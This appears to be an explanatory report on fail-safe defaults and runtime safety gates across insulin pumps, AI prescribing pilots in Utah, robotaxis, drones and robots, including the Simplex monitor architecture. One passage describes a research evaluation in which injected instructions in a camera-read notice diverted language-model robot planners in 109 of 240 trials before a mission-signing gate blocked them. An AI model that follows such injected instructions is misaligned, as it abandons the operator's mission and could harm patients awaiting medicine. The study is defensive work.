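Basal delivery is still safe only if the preset rate suits the patient's needs that day, and exercise or illness can change those needs. The last step is therefore an alarm and manual control. The patient checks glucose with a finger-prick and doses by hand, using the pump or, if the pump has failed, a syringe or insulin pen. This works only if the patient is awake, hears the alarm and has supplies within reach.

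### Machines that cannot pause

A ventilator has to keep running, so only its automatic adjustment can stop. If the oxygen sensor slips off a patient's finger, the device can hold the last accepted oxygen setting, or a somewhat higher one, and alert a nurse. For machines that control oxygen and anaesthetic gas, the FDA suggests a hard lower limit of 21% oxygen, the level in air. This limit applies whatever the algorithm proposes and even if the sensor is wrong, but 21% may be far too low for a patient with damaged lungs.

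For a pacemaker, the safe response to an unreliable sensor signal can be to keep pacing. A pacemaker normally withholds its pulse when it senses a natural heartbeat. Electrical interference can look like heartbeats and cause the device to withhold pulses that a dependent patient needs. Pacemakers therefore commonly respond to noise by ignoring the sensor and pacing at a fixed rate. There is a small risk that a pulse will land at the wrong moment in a natural beat and disturb the rhythm, but a patient who depends on the device faces a much greater risk if pacing stops. The FDA's guidance covers pacemakers only in part and notes that implanted devices may need considerations outside its scope.

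The right default for an anaesthesia pump changes during an operation. Stopping the pump in the middle of surgery may wake the patient, while running it at a high rate can lower blood pressure and weaken breathing. Holding a moderate preset rate is reasonable mid-operation, but stopping is better near the end, when the team wants the patient to wake. Unlike someone using an insulin pump at home, the patient normally has an anaesthetist in the room who can take over within seconds.

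### Recalls in which the default did the harm

In July 2025 the manufacturer Tandem Diabetes Care warned users of certain t:slim X2 insulin pumps about an error it calls Malfunction 16. The pump regularly tests its speaker by measuring the electric current through it. According to the company's letter to customers, the pump treats a measurement outside a set range as a speaker failure, then stops delivering insulin and can no longer operate. A wiring fault in some speakers made such measurements more common.

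According to the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction*, the company had received reports of 59 injuries and no deaths, and the agency placed the recall in its most serious category. The American College of Physicians' *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) lists 700 reported adverse events, meaning confirmed high blood glucose or a need for medical treatment.

Stopping insulin delivery when the speaker fails is a fail-closed default. A pump that can't sound an alarm can't audibly warn of a blocked tube or an empty cartridge, so its designers may have preferred stopping to unsupervised delivery. But this means a loudspeaker fault deprives the patient of insulin. The stop could also cut off the live glucose readings and trends on the pump when the patient needs them most. Continuing the preset basal rate while vibrating and messaging the user's phone would probably have been safer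 for the first few hours. Tandem's announced software update detects speaker failure earlier and adds persistent vibration alerts, which make the stop harder to miss but do not keep insulin flowing once it happens.

A software error in another Tandem pump, the Mobi, could cause it to falsely detect a failure in the motor that vibrates for alerts. According to the FDA's recall entry, the pump then stopped delivering insulin, ended any active glucose-monitoring session, and stopped sending data to the phone app. The FDA says Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths by November 4, 2025. This was a false block in the strict sense, because a self-check stopped all insulin delivery from a pump that could still deliver it.

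A third fault appeared when automation resumed after a gap. In pump software version 7.9, the Control-IQ+ dosing algorithm could miscalculate the glucose trend if the sensor lost connection and the reading was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The FDA warned that the pump could deliver too little or too much insulin. MobiHealthNews reported that the agency had named lost communication as a risk when it authorised an earlier version of the algorithm. The case also shows why the special control covers re-established communication as well as lost communication. When the signal returns, the algorithm has current readings but an incomplete history, so a cautious design would treat the first few readings as provisional.

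The injury reports show that stopping insulin in response to a faulty buzzer caused harm. We can't conclude from them that Tandem's pumps would have been safer without the self-checks, because the reports include only harm that people noticed and reported, and nobody counts the injuries that the checks prevented.

### Alarms, overrides and patient-built controllers

A fallback that relies on alerting the user works only if the user still pays attention to alerts. People who hear many unnecessary alarms may start to respond slowly, silence them or switch them off, which is called alarm fatigue. Even a fairly good alarm can cause it. If a patient has dangerously low blood sugar once a week and the device also raises one false alarm a day, only one alarm in eight is real, and some of the false ones will come at night. Making the alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but also gives the patient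 less warning of a real low.

Automation can also suppress useful alarms. The FDA's guidance describes a device that keeps a vital sign steady by giving more and more treatment. The monitor's alarm never sounds, because the vital sign stays normal while the patient deteriorates. The FDA therefore recommends that devices display current and past doses and signal when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected. On an insulin pump, hours of maximum dosing without a fall in glucose may mean the tube has come out and the patient is getting no insulin.

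Patients also override the gate. Most systems let the user order a dose by hand, which is necessary because the user may know about a meal or a failed sensor that the algorithm has not detected. Some users who find the automatic doses too low enter carbohydrates they haven't eaten to get more insulin. This is worse than an open override because the controller then calculates doses using false carbohydrate data. Setting very tight limits to avoid one kind of error may therefore lead users to enter false inputs.

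Other patients replaced the manufacturer's controller altogether. From the mid-2010s, people with diabetes published open-source software, including OpenAPS, AndroidAPS and Loop, that reads a commercial sensor and commands a commercial pump. The OpenAPS design leaves the pump's basal programme unchanged and issues temporary rates that expire, typically after 30 minutes, unless the software renews them. If the phone stops working or the software crashes, the last command lapses and the pump returns to its preset rate without having to detect a fault. However, a rate mistakenly set too high can run until it expires.

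The best test of an open-source automated insulin dosing system is the CREATE trial (Burnside et al., 2022). It randomly assigned 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes either to a version of AndroidAPS or to a pump and sensor without automatic dosing. Over 24 weeks, time in the target glucose range rose from about 61% to 71% in the open-source group and fell from about 58% to 55% in the other. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, or more than three hours a day. Neither group had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis.

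This trial is good evidence that patient-built control can work and has a large benefit, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. Only 44 people used the open-source system, so by the rule of three, the absence of severe events is compatible with a rate of up to about 7% per person over the trial. The comparison group did not use commercial automated systems, so the trial does not show that the open-source system is better than they are. People who build their own systems outside a trial also choose their own limits and have no manufacturer that must investigate faults and recall a bad version.

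### A gate around an AI that prescribes

Some clinical AI recommends treatments or writes prescriptions instead of controlling an actuator, and the patient picks up the drug hours or days later. A gate can still control these systems' outputs, and the delay makes it realistic to include a human reviewer in the gate.

Utah began such an experiment on October 5, 2026, with an app from Nolla Health that assesses acne and issues first prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Patients answer a medical questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and the software scores the severity and picks a treatment. The state has agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company for 12 months. In the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state declines to endorse the technology and bars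 the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the app can choose from only eight topical medicines. That list is a permission rule of the kind Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* lists severe acne, pregnancy and a weakened immune system among the exclusions, and the pilot also excludes all oral drugs. If the software is not confident enough to recommend a treatment, it refers the patient to a physician, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*.

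A refusal does little harm here, since a patient who has to wait for a doctor has acne for a while longer. But Utah also has a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI handles prescription renewals, and a blocked renewal of a heart medicine could leave a patient without a drug they depend on. A wrong approval can also do harm. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports a warning from Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, that a provider may need to adjust a medicine if blood results are abnormal.

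In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot and objected that the state had not consulted it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs, and in November a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

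### Loosening review after 100 and 500 patients

Physician review of Nolla's prescriptions loosens in three stages. The Pulse of NH's *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description:

| Patients | Physician review | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
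| Up to 500 | The AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| After 500 | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that, besides the count, moving the pilot forward requires the AI to agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and never miss a "hard stop", a patient who does not qualify for the drug and whom the software must pass to a physician. Holland & Knight adds that there must be no serious adverse events and that the state must approve each step in writing.

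The case for loosening begins with the shortage of doctors. Nolla puts the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah at 61 days and counts 11 counties without one. These are the company's own figures, but a state would understandably want specialists to spend less time on mild acne. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that dermatologists could concentrate on melanoma instead. He also said that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

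Permanent full review also becomes less useful over time. A physician who agrees with 95 of every 100 prescriptions may start to approve them by habit, a form of the complacency the FDA's guidance warns about. The likely harms of acne creams are redness, dryness and peeling, which patients can see and which usually fade when they stop the treatment. Review that responds to reported side effects works better for these harms than for ones patients can't notice.

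The argument against is that 100 patients are too few for a precise test. If each patient gets one prescription, a system whose true agreement rate is 90% has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100, and a system exactly at the 95% target has an almost 40% chance of missing it. If no patient is seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients, or 0.6% after 500.

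The hard stops are a bigger problem because they are rare and are the cases in which the gate matters most. If five of the first 100 patients should be stopped, and the software stops all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. If it stops all 25 such patients among the first 500, the limit falls to about 11%. The 5% share is illustrative, but any small share gives a similar result. Pre-launch testing could fill this gap if it included many patients who did not qualify, but it is unclear from the total of 10,000 cases how many such patients there were.

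Reviewing a sample of prescriptions afterwards is a weak way to find isolated errors. If the app writes 200 prescriptions in a month and two are wrong, a 10% sample has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. The patient already has the drug by the time of the review, so the review can only monitor the system, not act as a gate.

A bill that Utah officials drafted in November 2026 takes the same view. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a meaningful review requires a licensed provider to assess the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the power to reject it. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, and review by a clinician with too many outputs to judge do not count. The draft would allow Nolla's later stages only under an agreement with the state like the one the company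 already has. It has no bill number yet and may change.

The staged plan is reasonable for eight acne creams, but the same schedule would be hard to defend for insulin, where one wrong dose can kill. A better trigger for reducing review would be the number of difficult cases the system has handled, rather than the total number of patients. Doctronic's pilot is a partial step toward this. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the AI may act alone in that class, so a clean record in one class doesn't reduce the review required in another. The count should also restart when the company changes the model.

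## Safe states in vehicles, drones and robots

When a gate on a car refuses the planner's path, the car is still moving, and something has to stop it. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) defines the intended end point, called a minimal risk condition, as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that gets the car there.

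*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that a "minimal risk condition" only has to be a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option available. Under the ISO standard, the vehicle should make the safest achievable stop rather than the quickest one, so the manoeuvre normally avoids hard braking, and it may break a traffic rule by ending in a live lane. Once the manoeuvre starts, the system cannot return to normal driving automatically. Because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the triggers, the standard does not cover how to detect a failure or when to begin the manoeuvre, which leaves that decision to a gate.

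How much a vehicle must do alone depends on its level of automation, on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the engineering body SAE International. At level 2, the driver supervises constantly. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. At levels 4 and 5, the system, not the driver, must reach the minimal risk condition (Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). Robotaxis are level 4, so they drive themselves only within their operational design domain, the roads, speeds and weather they were built for.

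### Four ways to stop

The options are ordered so that each one needs more of the car to keep working, and for longer, than the one before. The distances and times below are illustrative and assume a starting speed of 30 m/s.

| Manoeuvre | What must keep working | Distance and time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brakes and their power supply | 150 m in 10 seconds at a gentle 3 m/s² |
| In-lane stop | The above, plus steering and an estimate of the lane | The same |
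| Roadside stop | The above, plus propulsion, side and rear sensing, and a way to tell that the shoulder is clear | Several hundred metres, perhaps 20 seconds |
| Reduced speed to a chosen place | Almost the whole driving system, including the map | 3 km in 200 seconds at 15 m/s |

Stopping in a straight line is safe only on a straight road. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, a car that brakes hard without steering and stops in 75 metres ends up about 5.6 metres to the side of its path, more than the width of a lane. Steering to stay in the lane while stopping prevents this but leaves the car where others may hit it. Stopping on the shoulder removes that danger, but the car has to cross traffic with equipment that may already be faulty.

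The right safe state depends on the fault as well as the road. In Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition*, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might halt at once. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions, so that a damaged car can take the best one it can still reach.

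A car with a driver on board needs to keep driving only briefly after a fault, until the driver takes over. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the minimal risk manoeuvre begins. At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds. A level 4 car has no one to hand over to, so its brakes, steering, sensing and power must be fail-operational, which designers usually achieve by duplicating them.

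A backup works only if it fails independently of the main unit. Suppose a steering unit fails once in 10,000 hours, and an equally reliable backup must then last for a 200-second drive to safety. If the failures are independent, the car loses both units during that drive about 0.6 times per billion hours. If just 1% of faults disable both units together, for example through a shared battery, the rate is about 1,000 per billion hours. A car whose second steering motor uses the same power supply as the first is therefore far from fail-operational.

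### What the rules require in late 2026

On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the newest international rules, a framework for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The framework has two texts for different legal systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve a vehicle type before sale, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States.

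Neither text binds manufacturers yet. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's member countries six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Each country decides whether to write the global regulation into national law, and the United States almost certainly will not, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft.

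| Instrument | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Driver assistance | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Automated driving systems | Adopted by the forum, not yet in force |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Automated driving systems | Needs national action |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Approval of fully automated vehicles | In force, last consolidated in March 2026 |
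| ISO 23793-1 | Straight and in-lane stops | Published in 2024, voluntary |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 | Faulty electronics; hazards without a fault | Published, voluntary |

The new UN rules are based on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must also run audited safety management throughout the system's life and monitor its performance on the road. The draft sets no numerical performance limits, and Sidley describes its driving requirements as qualitative. For example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to reduce its severity.

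The requirements are similarly flexible about the safe state, specifying when a vehicle needs to reach it but leaving the route and end point to the manufacturer. According to the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs, the negotiators replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" during drafting. The new wording is a weaker claim, which is an improvement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that the vehicle should end fully stopped with its parking brake on, which could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot.

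This leaves a gap in reporting. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft from April, notes that a manufacturer must report a failure to reach the condition, but need not report a completed stop under that heading, even if the stop is in an unsafe place or causes conflicts on the way. A regulator that counts only failed stops would learn little about completed stops with these problems.

ISO 26262 covers parts and software that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as built but are still dangerous, as in the best-documented robotaxi crash. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO 21448 emphasizes detecting when a machine has left its design domain and triggering a fallback.

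### The Cruise crash in October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her path. A human-driven Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructs what followed from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with its front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to move again while she was still underneath.

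The software last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the impact. After that it registered only occupied space, and it classified the collision as a side impact. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's response to a collision depended on the type of collision, and in many cases the car would pull over out of traffic. The car therefore followed its default for a side impact and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph, although its cameras had her legs in view throughout. According to Koopman, the car might have gone as far as 100 feet, but her body made a wheel slip, and the software responded by slowing the car to a stop.

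The investigators found no hardware or software failure. Each part worked as designed, but the manoeuvre meant to reduce risk caused serious further injury. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over.

The choice looks poor even on the evidence the software had. Staying put would have blocked one lane of a city street until a person could look at the video, while moving could kill someone under the car. Even if the software had assigned a 99% probability to a side impact, the remaining 1% would have been a strong reason to wait those few seconds. A pessimistic gate would have kept "person under the car" among its plausible explanations, because a pedestrian had been directly ahead a moment earlier and the software had then lost track of them.

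Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said that updated collision detection would have kept the car stationary. It estimated that, without the update, the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The update corrects how the software classifies such a crash. Koopman asks for a stricter default, under which the car does not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is unambiguous, including anyone underneath it. This is a permission rule in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, and it would also protect against misclassifications not yet seen.

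A Waymo robotaxi used the alternative in January 2026 after hitting a student near a school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, states that the car stopped in its lane. A remote worker in Michigan called 911 and only later directed the car to the kerb. That was the right order, although the case was much easier than Cruise's because the student had minor injuries and had walked clear.

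### The Waymo stoppage in December 2025

Stopping is not always the cautious choice, although Cruise's car should have stayed still. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo published its explanation a few days later. Its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm its interpretation of the scene before it proceeds. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small. The outage produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for a response.

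This default was fail-closed, which is sensible for a single car at a single dark signal. The trouble came from a cause that all the cars shared. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, so that together they clear 40 a minute. If 10 requests arrive each minute, hardly anyone waits. If 60 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after a quarter of an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one faces a delay of seven and a half minutes. (These figures are invented, but any team sized for ordinary days behaves this way.)

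A fleet-wide stop changes c, the cost of blocking, in the threshold formula (B + c)/(B + L). Take B = 1 and L = 999 again, and suppose the worst plausible estimate of the probability of harm from crossing is 0.003. If only one car has to wait and c = 1, the threshold is 0.002 and the gate should hold the car. If hundreds of cars are already stuck, stopping another may delay a fire engine or trap the cars behind it. If that raises c to 4, the threshold becomes 0.005 and the gate should let the car cross. A gate that uses information only about its own car can't distinguish these two cases.

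But the risk of crossing also rises in a blackout, because human drivers at dark junctions are less predictable. Waymo said it would revise the confirmation checks for its current scale, improve its emergency planning, and give its cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively. That last change in effect loosens a gate in the conditions that trigger it, so it should be tested in those conditions. An operator can also respond without changing the gate, by refusing new trips as soon as signals fail across a district and sending cars to park while they can still reach a parking place.

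International rules offer little guidance here yet. GlobalAutoRegs lists remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the UN working group left out of the first version and plans to address later. It is also doubtful whether a waiting car counts as having made a minimal risk manoeuvre, since ISO treats temporary stops within the design domain as part of ordinary driving. A manufacturer could therefore test its official fallback thoroughly without testing the waiting behaviour, which is the default that causes the most trouble.

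Designers could also draw opposite lessons from the two cases. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have been eager to clear the lane because the public had criticized earlier robotaxis for stalling and blocking streets. A company that responds to each incident by making its cars generally more inclined to move, or to stop, will tend to replace one kind of harm with the other. The decision needs to depend on what is under, behind and around the car. Stopping on a level crossing or in a burning tunnel is dangerous even for a single vehicle.

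### Hover, return or land

A drone in flight cannot park where it is, as a car can in its lane. Commercial drones already come with default responses to a lost radio link or a low battery. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets the operator choose among holding position, returning and landing.

Hovering leaves the drone's other options available and gives the link time to recover. The drone normally needs satellite positioning or a camera to hold its position against the wind, and it has to switch to another action before the battery runs out.

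Returning to the launch point is a good response to a lost link, because the pilot is there and the ground is known to be clear. The drone needs a working position estimate, a stored home location, a height that clears every obstacle on the way, and enough energy. Wind can make the energy needed hard to judge. A drone that flies at 12 m/s through the air covers 2 kilometres in 100 seconds with an 8 m/s wind behind it. Against the same wind it makes only 4 m/s over the ground, so the return takes 500 seconds. A rule that sends the drone home at half battery would not leave it enough energy to get back.

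Landing immediately uses the least energy and needs no route, so it is usually the last step when a drone's battery is nearly empty. It is safe over an empty field but not over a motorway, a lake or a crowd, and a drone without a downward camera can't distinguish between them.

A sensible default is therefore to hover briefly, return home while there is enough energy, and land when there is not. The order changes with the fault. A drone that has lost its position estimate can't navigate home and may have to descend where it is, whereas one with a failing motor should land immediately, even if its communication link is working perfectly. Operators of large fleets also face Waymo's problem, since a network failure that sends every delivery drone home at once could crowd the airspace above the depot.

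### Robots that take instructions from language models

Factory robots have had several kinds of stop for decades. The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes three: cutting power immediately, braking under control and then cutting power, and braking under control with the power left on. The choice matters because an arm that loses power may drop its load and a walking robot that loses power falls over, while an arm that freezes may keep a person pinned.

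A language model that plans a robot's work creates a different problem, because an action can be physically safe even if nobody asked for it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot carrying medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera reads a printed notice that the station has closed and deliveries should go to Station 103. The new route involves no collision or excessive speed, so a gate that checks only physical safety approves it.

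AuthGuard-R adds a second gate. Before the robot sets off, the operator signs a digital mission that lists the permitted actions, objects, areas and times. An action a may go ahead in state s at time t only if it passes both checks:

S(s, a) = 1 and a ∈ Π(s, t)

Here S is the physical safety test and Π is the set of actions that the signed mission allows at that moment. The system also labels all information with its origin. The robot may use text read by its camera to learn about obstacles, but only an authenticated operator or supervisor may change its destination.

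A gate this strict would be dangerous if it also governed emergencies. If a mission expired while the robot was in a doorway, the robot would not have permission to move aside. The design therefore lets mission actions fail closed but approves a small set of emergency actions in advance. Choosing these actions requires designers to work out the robot's safe states beforehand, as they must for a car. Attackers could also abuse an emergency stop that needs no permission. Chepuri and Srivastava describe attacks that feed a robot false but plausible warnings to keep it stopped, and such a stop is easy to abuse in this way. Repeated stops are themselves harmful when a robot is carrying urgent medicine.

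In the evaluation, the researchers used injected instructions to try to divert two language models acting as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the instructions in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. It also blocked 11 attacks that the researchers built by hand. If the trials are independent, 109 rejections without a miss are compatible with a miss rate of up to about 2.8%, by the rule of three. A more important limit is that the proofs cover forged signatures and reused missions, but not a robot that confuses two rooms or an operator who signs too broad a mission. AuthGuard-R has not yet been tested in a robot simulator, so it remains a research prototype.

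If the notice about Station 101 is true, the gate will refuse a correct diversion, and the medicine will wait until a supervisor signs a new mission. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how quickly someone responds, and the San Francisco outage exposed this dependence as a weakness.

### Safe steps towards a dead end

A gate that refuses any manoeuvre with no safe way out a few seconds later can still let a machine head for a dead end that is minutes away. Suppose the drone with the wind behind it has a 20-minute battery, and flies outward at 20 m/s and back at 4 m/s. It has to turn round after 200 seconds, when it is 4 kilometres away and five-sixths of its battery remains. At 210 seconds it can no longer get home, but a gate that looks ten seconds ahead still approves the next command, because the air ahead is clear and the battery is over 80% charged.

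Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, study the same problem for cars in simulation. They describe a mission by the car's checkpoints, goal, areas to avoid and remaining fuel budget. Their monitor predicts the effects of each high-level command several steps ahead and accepts the command only if every predicted state is safe for the vehicle and leaves the mission achievable. Otherwise a fallback controller slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

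The researchers ran each of six designs 108 times. They inserted faulty commands that skipped a checkpoint, entered a forbidden area or wasted the budget.

| Design | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Looks ahead, vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Checks the mission, current state only | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
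| Looks ahead, vehicle safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The two remaining designs, both established methods for vehicle safety, also detected none of the mission faults because they were not built to look for them. The monitor in the third row, which checked only the current state of the mission, caught many of the faults. But it did not increase the number of completed missions compared with having no monitor, because it often intervened after the damage was done. It also intervened over five times as often as the monitor that looked ahead.

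Even the best design failed in 27% of runs and missed about four in ten faults. These percentages are weak evidence about real roads, because the test used a simple highway simulator and a rule-based planner, with a small additional trial of a learned driving policy. A failed mission is also not necessarily unsafe, since a car that misses a checkpoint may still park safely. For the drone, though, finishing the flight and staying safe are nearly the same thing, so its gate needs to check on every command that at least one landing place remains within reach. Engineers can use speed, distance and delay to calculate how late a gate can switch to its fallback controller.

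## Handing control to a simple controller in time

A fallback controller helps only if it takes over while it can still succeed, and for the car in fog, the stopping distance sets that deadline. At 30 m/s the car needs 82.5 metres to react and stop, excluding the 5-metre margin. If the fallback starts an emergency stop when a stationary lorry is 82.5 metres ahead, the car stops just short of it. If the gate switches only when the lorry is 80 metres ahead, less than a tenth of a second later, the car hits it at about 5.5 m/s (20 km/h), even with perfect brakes.

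### The Simplex architecture

The classic design for this handover is Simplex. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues developed it in the 1990s so that engineers could safely try new control software on dangerous machinery. It has three parts. A high-performance controller, which today may be a neural network, normally runs the machine although nobody has verified it. A fallback controller does less but is simple enough to analyse. A monitor acts as the gate, deciding which controller drives the actuator.

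The monitor checks only whether a command would leave the machine in a state that the fallback can handle. It does not have to establish whether the command is correct, which may be impossible for a complex controller, as Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The monitor rejects any command that might leave the machine in a state the fallback cannot handle, and allows all others. The high-performance controller can therefore be clumsy or wrong, as long as the fallback can recover from its mistakes.

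Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an in-service example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses the older, simpler control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can stabilise. Neither controller is a learned model, and the AI versions described below are research prototypes. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose Simplex as the last layer of protection for vehicles and drones that use large AI models. They note that the fallback need not match the AI's abilities, since braking or hovering may be enough.

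### Why the monitor has to look ahead

The recoverable set contains all the conditions from which the fallback controller can still bring the system to safety. For the car, these are the combinations of speed and clear distance at which braking prevents a crash.

An insulin pump shows why a monitor must check more than the present state. Suppose the fallback is to stop delivery, and each unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL. (The example ignores meals and the glucose that the liver releases.) Glucose is 180 and 2 units are still active. If the pump stops now, glucose will settle at 100, so the present state is recoverable. The AI proposes one more unit, which would lower glucose to 60, below the usual limit of 70. Stopping the pump after that dose could not remove the insulin. A monitor that checks only the present state would allow the dose, because the state becomes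 unrecoverable only once the insulin is in the body.

The rule can be written compactly. Let x be the present state, u the proposed command, f(x, u) the predicted state at the next check, and R the recoverable set. The monitor allows u only if

f(x, u) ∈ R

and otherwise hands control to the fallback. If the system starts inside R and the fallback never takes it outside, then the system is still inside R after every step, whichever controller acted. This argument assumes that the monitor has the true state, that the prediction is accurate and that the handover finishes in time. The monitor should check the present state as well, because a gust of wind or a push can move a machine without any command.

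*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers give every monitored condition a required response and a deadline, because detecting a problem is useless once it is too late to intervene safely.

### The pendulum

*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026, first released in September 2025) describes two small Simplex systems built around neural networks. One balances a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and a pole swings freely from the arm's end. Keeping the pole upright takes constant correction, so the safe state requires active control. A 769-parameter network trained in simulation normally does the balancing, and a standard linear controller is the fallback.

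The state x consists of two angles and two angular speeds. No formula gives the exact recoverable set, so the researchers approximated it with an ellipsoid and calculated an instability index:

index = xᵀPx

P is a 4 × 4 matrix that weights the four quantities and their combinations. The researchers chose it to make the region where the index is below 1 as large as possible while keeping it inside the recoverable set. The index is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced. The monitor hands over to the fallback when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it drops below 0.1. Suppose that the index takes these four values in turn:

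| Index | Controller in charge | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Neural network | The index is below 1 |
| 1.02 | Fallback | The index has passed 1 |
| 0.4 | Fallback | The index is not yet below 0.1 |
| 0.09 | Neural network | The index is below 0.1 |

At 0.4 the fallback keeps control, although the pole is closer to balance than it was at 0.7, when the network had control. The gap between the thresholds stops the controllers from alternating rapidly, but it also leaves the less capable controller in charge for longer. The gap is wide because the index grows with the square of the deviation, so 0.1 is about 32% of the way from balance to the boundary and 0.7 is about 84%.

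The monitor runs every 2 ms and the control task every 4 ms. Within each 4 ms control cycle, the network must receive the measurements and return its answer. The longest end-to-end time in 10,000 timing measurements was 3.976 ms, just 0.024 ms short of the deadline. But 10,000 cycles cover only 40 seconds of operation. By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 answers could still miss the deadline, or about one every 13 seconds. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's answer is fresh and can switch to the fallback if it is not. The monitor took less than 4 microseconds to calculate the index and less than 4 microseconds to choose a controller.

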